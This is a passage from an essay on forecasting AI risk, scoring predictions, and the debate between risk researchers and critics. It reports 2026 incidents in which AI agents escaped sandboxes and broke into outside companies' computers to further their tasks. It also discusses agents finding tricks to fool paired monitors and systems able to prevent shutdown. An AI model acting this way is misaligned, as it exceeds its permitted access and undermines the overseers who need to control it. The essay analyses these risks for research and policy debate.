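Enthusiasts have made the opposite mistake. *AI 2027* predicted progress in 2025 about 1.5 times as fast as what occurred. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year, and another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of mathematics' million-dollar prize problems in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* grades Musk's prediction as mostly false and the other forecaster's as false.

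A few skeptics now register their own predictions. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" and nothing particularly scary will have happened. Such predictions are welcome, but the wording needs to be more precise. If AI is already making Anthropic's research 1.7 times as fast, someone could call the first prediction false today, and the writer could reasonably answer that he meant something else.

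### What the 2026 incidents show

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into outside companies' computers. To risk researchers, these incidents look like small versions of what they had warned about, because the agents broke a rule when doing so helped with their task. LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes.

Both descriptions can be correct. A leak explains how an agent got out but not why it tried to. A better sandbox would fix the leak, but how reassuring that is depends on whether sandboxes will improve faster than agents' ability to escape them.

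Some critics had already allowed for such incidents. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira asked Prakash Narayanan, a podcaster who favors rapid AI progress, whether something far more shocking than the attack on Hugging Face could persuade him that the danger was real. Narayanan (not the Princeton computer scientist) said he expected much crazier things to happen and still ruled out the death of all humans. His position is consistent, because if he expects such incidents whether or not AI is dangerous, they shouldn't change his mind much. But he then needs to name other evidence that would change it.

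The incidents don't establish Thorstad's third claim, that AI systems would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity, because an agent may break into a computer to help with its current task without any lasting interest in power. We also can't calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many agents had the same opportunity and didn't take it. And they are poor evidence about whether people will keep catching such agents, because we can't count the ones that went undetected.

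How agents behave after the repairs should be more informative. If developers fix the weaknesses and more capable agents stay within their limits for two years, the incidents will look like accidents of an immature technology. If each new generation of agents gets past its limits in a different way, LeCun's explanation will become much harder to defend.

### "We Must Act Now"

Economists made the most visible concession of the year in July 2026. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organized a three-point statement. Its initial signatories were more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates (Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026)). Two days later it had almost 2,000 signatures, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signatories agree that AI may become radically more powerful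 within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the change now and build the institutions needed to steer AI so that it complements people.

Some of the signatories are surprising. Acemoglu signed a text that allows for a far larger economic transformation than he has estimated. Brynjolfsson signed it too, after telling Fortune (2026) that many of Acemoglu's projections puzzled him. Cowen also signed, though in 2023 he had warned against empowering the state because of an uncertain danger.

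The only risk the signatories name is large-scale job displacement, and they don't mention extinction or loss of control. Someone who thinks AI has no chance of killing everyone could sign, so a risk researcher can't count the 16 Nobel laureates as allies on that question. The signatories also say only that AI "may" become more powerful, which someone could accept at a probability of 5% or 90%, and they propose no policies or dates. Axios attributes the broad agreement to this vagueness. If each signatory had given a probability for the statement's first sentence, we would know how much the profession had conceded.

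The technology companies have moved a little toward the economists. The Decoder reported that Sam Altman said he was "pretty sure" AI had so far created more jobs than it had destroyed, and that Dario Amodei described automation more as a way to make workers productive than as a threat to their jobs.

John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, refused to sign. He told the Cato Institute that he hopes AI will be one of the defining technologies of the age, like the steam engine. But he points out that American growth has stayed near 2 or 3% through every earlier invention, and that people who lost their jobs found other work each time. He also finds it absurd to demand that policymakers steer something while admitting that nobody understands it. He thinks governments mostly slow technology down to protect the politically influential, and he blames vague fears for holding back nuclear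 power for a generation. He would wait for actual problems and then respond, as people did with aviation safety.

Bryan Caplan agreed with him. "I favour guardrails for the people who build guardrails for awesome new technologies," he wrote, according to The National. Noah Smith didn't sign either. He argued in Noahpinion that inventors can't know whether a technology will replace workers or help them, and that James Watt couldn't have predicted most uses of steam power.

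The Geek Way's *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* offers an alternative to the letter that concedes more about AI. It describes AI as "likely" to become radically more powerful, whereas the signatories wrote only that it "may". It objects to steering AI and calls instead for institutions that can respond quickly. So at least some of the dissent is about what governments can do well, and better forecasts of AI wouldn't settle it.

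Waiting and responding is a sensible policy for harms that a society can survive many times. Early cars killed many people before manufacturers added seat belts and airbags, but the industry and the public survived to learn from those deaths. The policy works less well if the first serious failure is permanent, or if the change is over before anyone has responded. Korinek made the second point when he said that steam and electricity gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them a few years. Cochrane's position therefore depends on institutions catching failures in time, and he could say how quickly he expects them to do so.

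Cochrane also complains that nobody has identified a market failure, which economists are supposed to do before they regulate something. Risk researchers should answer him in those terms. He may be right about jobs, but the market failure is fairly easy to name for a catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $500 billion, as OpenAI was in October 2025, releases a system that kills a million people. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure American regulators use, the damage is $10 trillion, and the company can pay at most 5% of it. It has too little reason to be careful, because other people bear the rest. Cochrane could reply that compulsory insurance would fix this better than a licensing agency, whose officials he fears might use it for censorship. That would be a narrower and more useful debate than whether to "act now".

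### What risk researchers still owe

Risk researchers should make more dated predictions about events well short of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project does this for capabilities, but hardly anyone does it for alignment or oversight. According to Mowshowitz, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said in November 2026 that AI was on pace for very rapid progress, with a potential takeover in 6 to 12 months. Nobody can score that forecast, because "potential" doesn't give a probability. If Christiano added one and listed what he expects to see by next spring, people could start checking his forecast while there was still time to act on it.

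Risk researchers should also say what would make them less worried. When Kokotajlo and his colleagues changed their forecast dates, they published their reasons. But a later date isn't the same as a lower risk, since a researcher could move a forecast from 2027 to 2032 without reconsidering whether AI will be hard to align. Mowshowitz says he has not seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well. He could describe the test results that would convince him that a plan had made a good outcome likely.

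Forecasts need to be more clearly separated from advocacy. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's sequel to *AI 2027*, describes the project's preferred plan, in which America and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* gives its economic figures as 50% growth in 2032, an average of 100% a year through 2037, and employment of only 12%. The economy would end up around 50 times bigger. A reader can't easily tell whether the project expects these numbers or is illustrating what its policy would make possible.

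The newsletter's writer found the growth figures so absurd that he was inclined to dismiss the whole scenario. That goes too far, because the warnings about control could be right even if the economics are wrong. But it shows that readers may reject a proposal because they doubt the prediction published with it. Researchers could publish the forecast first, and then say which policies they would support if the risk were 1%, 10% or 50%. If someone's answer is the same for all three, their choice of policy doesn't depend on the forecast.

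### What critics still owe

A critic who gives only an overall probability hides the most useful part of their view. These two invented critics both put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and think that it would require very capable AI:

| | Doubts capability | Trusts control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of very capable AI by 2050 | 5% | 90% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it arrives | 20% | 1.1% |
| Overall risk | 1% | 1% |
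| Overall risk once such AI is certain to arrive | 20% | 1.1% |

The two critics would vote the same way today, but METR's estimate should alarm the first and hardly affect the second. Anyone who rejects the danger because current AI is unimpressive should therefore say what they would think if it became impressive. Pinker and LeCun could both do this without conceding that AI will become impressive.

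Critics who trust control also have to explain how it would last. Oversight has to keep working as new systems are built, and it has to work in every company and country that builds them. If the chance of a permanent failure is 0.1% a year, the total risk over 75 years is about 7%; at 1% a year, it is 53%. Critics would need to explain who monitors the systems, why those people would keep up as the systems improve, and what happens when a competitor skips the precautions to save money.

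Finally, critics should give a number for the worst case, and it shouldn't be zero. Narayanan told Shapira that the chance of doom by 2050 is "literally zero", because AI has many players and competition will stop any one system from taking over. Competition is a real reason to lower the estimate, but no evidence can change a probability of zero, since zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Narayanan also gives a 5% chance that every human body will have been discarded for a silicon one by 2050, which many people would count as doom. He claimed that all economists agree with him, yet the title of an earlier debate on the same show gives Noah Smith's estimate as 0.1%, which is very low but can still change with evidence.

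### Can anyone test a catastrophe in advance?

People on both sides could object that scoring forecasts can't show whether the risk of extinction is 1% or 20%, because extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to learn from it.

Engineers face a milder version of this problem with nuclear reactors. They can't run reactors to failure to measure how often meltdowns happen, so they test the pumps, valves and alarms and work out how failures could combine. The same approach fits Carlsmith's argument, because people can test parts of its premises about alignment and oversight.

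It is hard to judge how well safeguards work in combination. Suppose two monitoring systems each miss 5% of an agent's attempts to break the rules. If they fail independently, only 0.25% of attempts get past both. If the same tricks fool both, the figure is 5%, 20 times higher. Unlike a faulty valve, a capable agent might look for such tricks, so testers have to attack the monitors together as well as one at a time.

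Clean test results also prove less than people tend to assume. If 300 trials produce no serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, because a system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 300. At a million uses a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 serious failures daily. Testers would need about three million clean trials to lower the upper limit to one in a million.

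Even perfect tests of today's systems wouldn't settle the disagreement, because people can still switch these systems off, and the argument for catastrophe is about systems that could prevent that. A researcher can reasonably expect behavior to change once a system has a real chance of preventing a shutdown, while a critic can reasonably expect habits learned in training to persist. Each could say how much their estimate of the risk depends on this question. If a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% would lower it only to 18% after years of excellent results on everything testable, most of the disagreement is about what tests can't measure, and both sides should know that before they spend years on testing.
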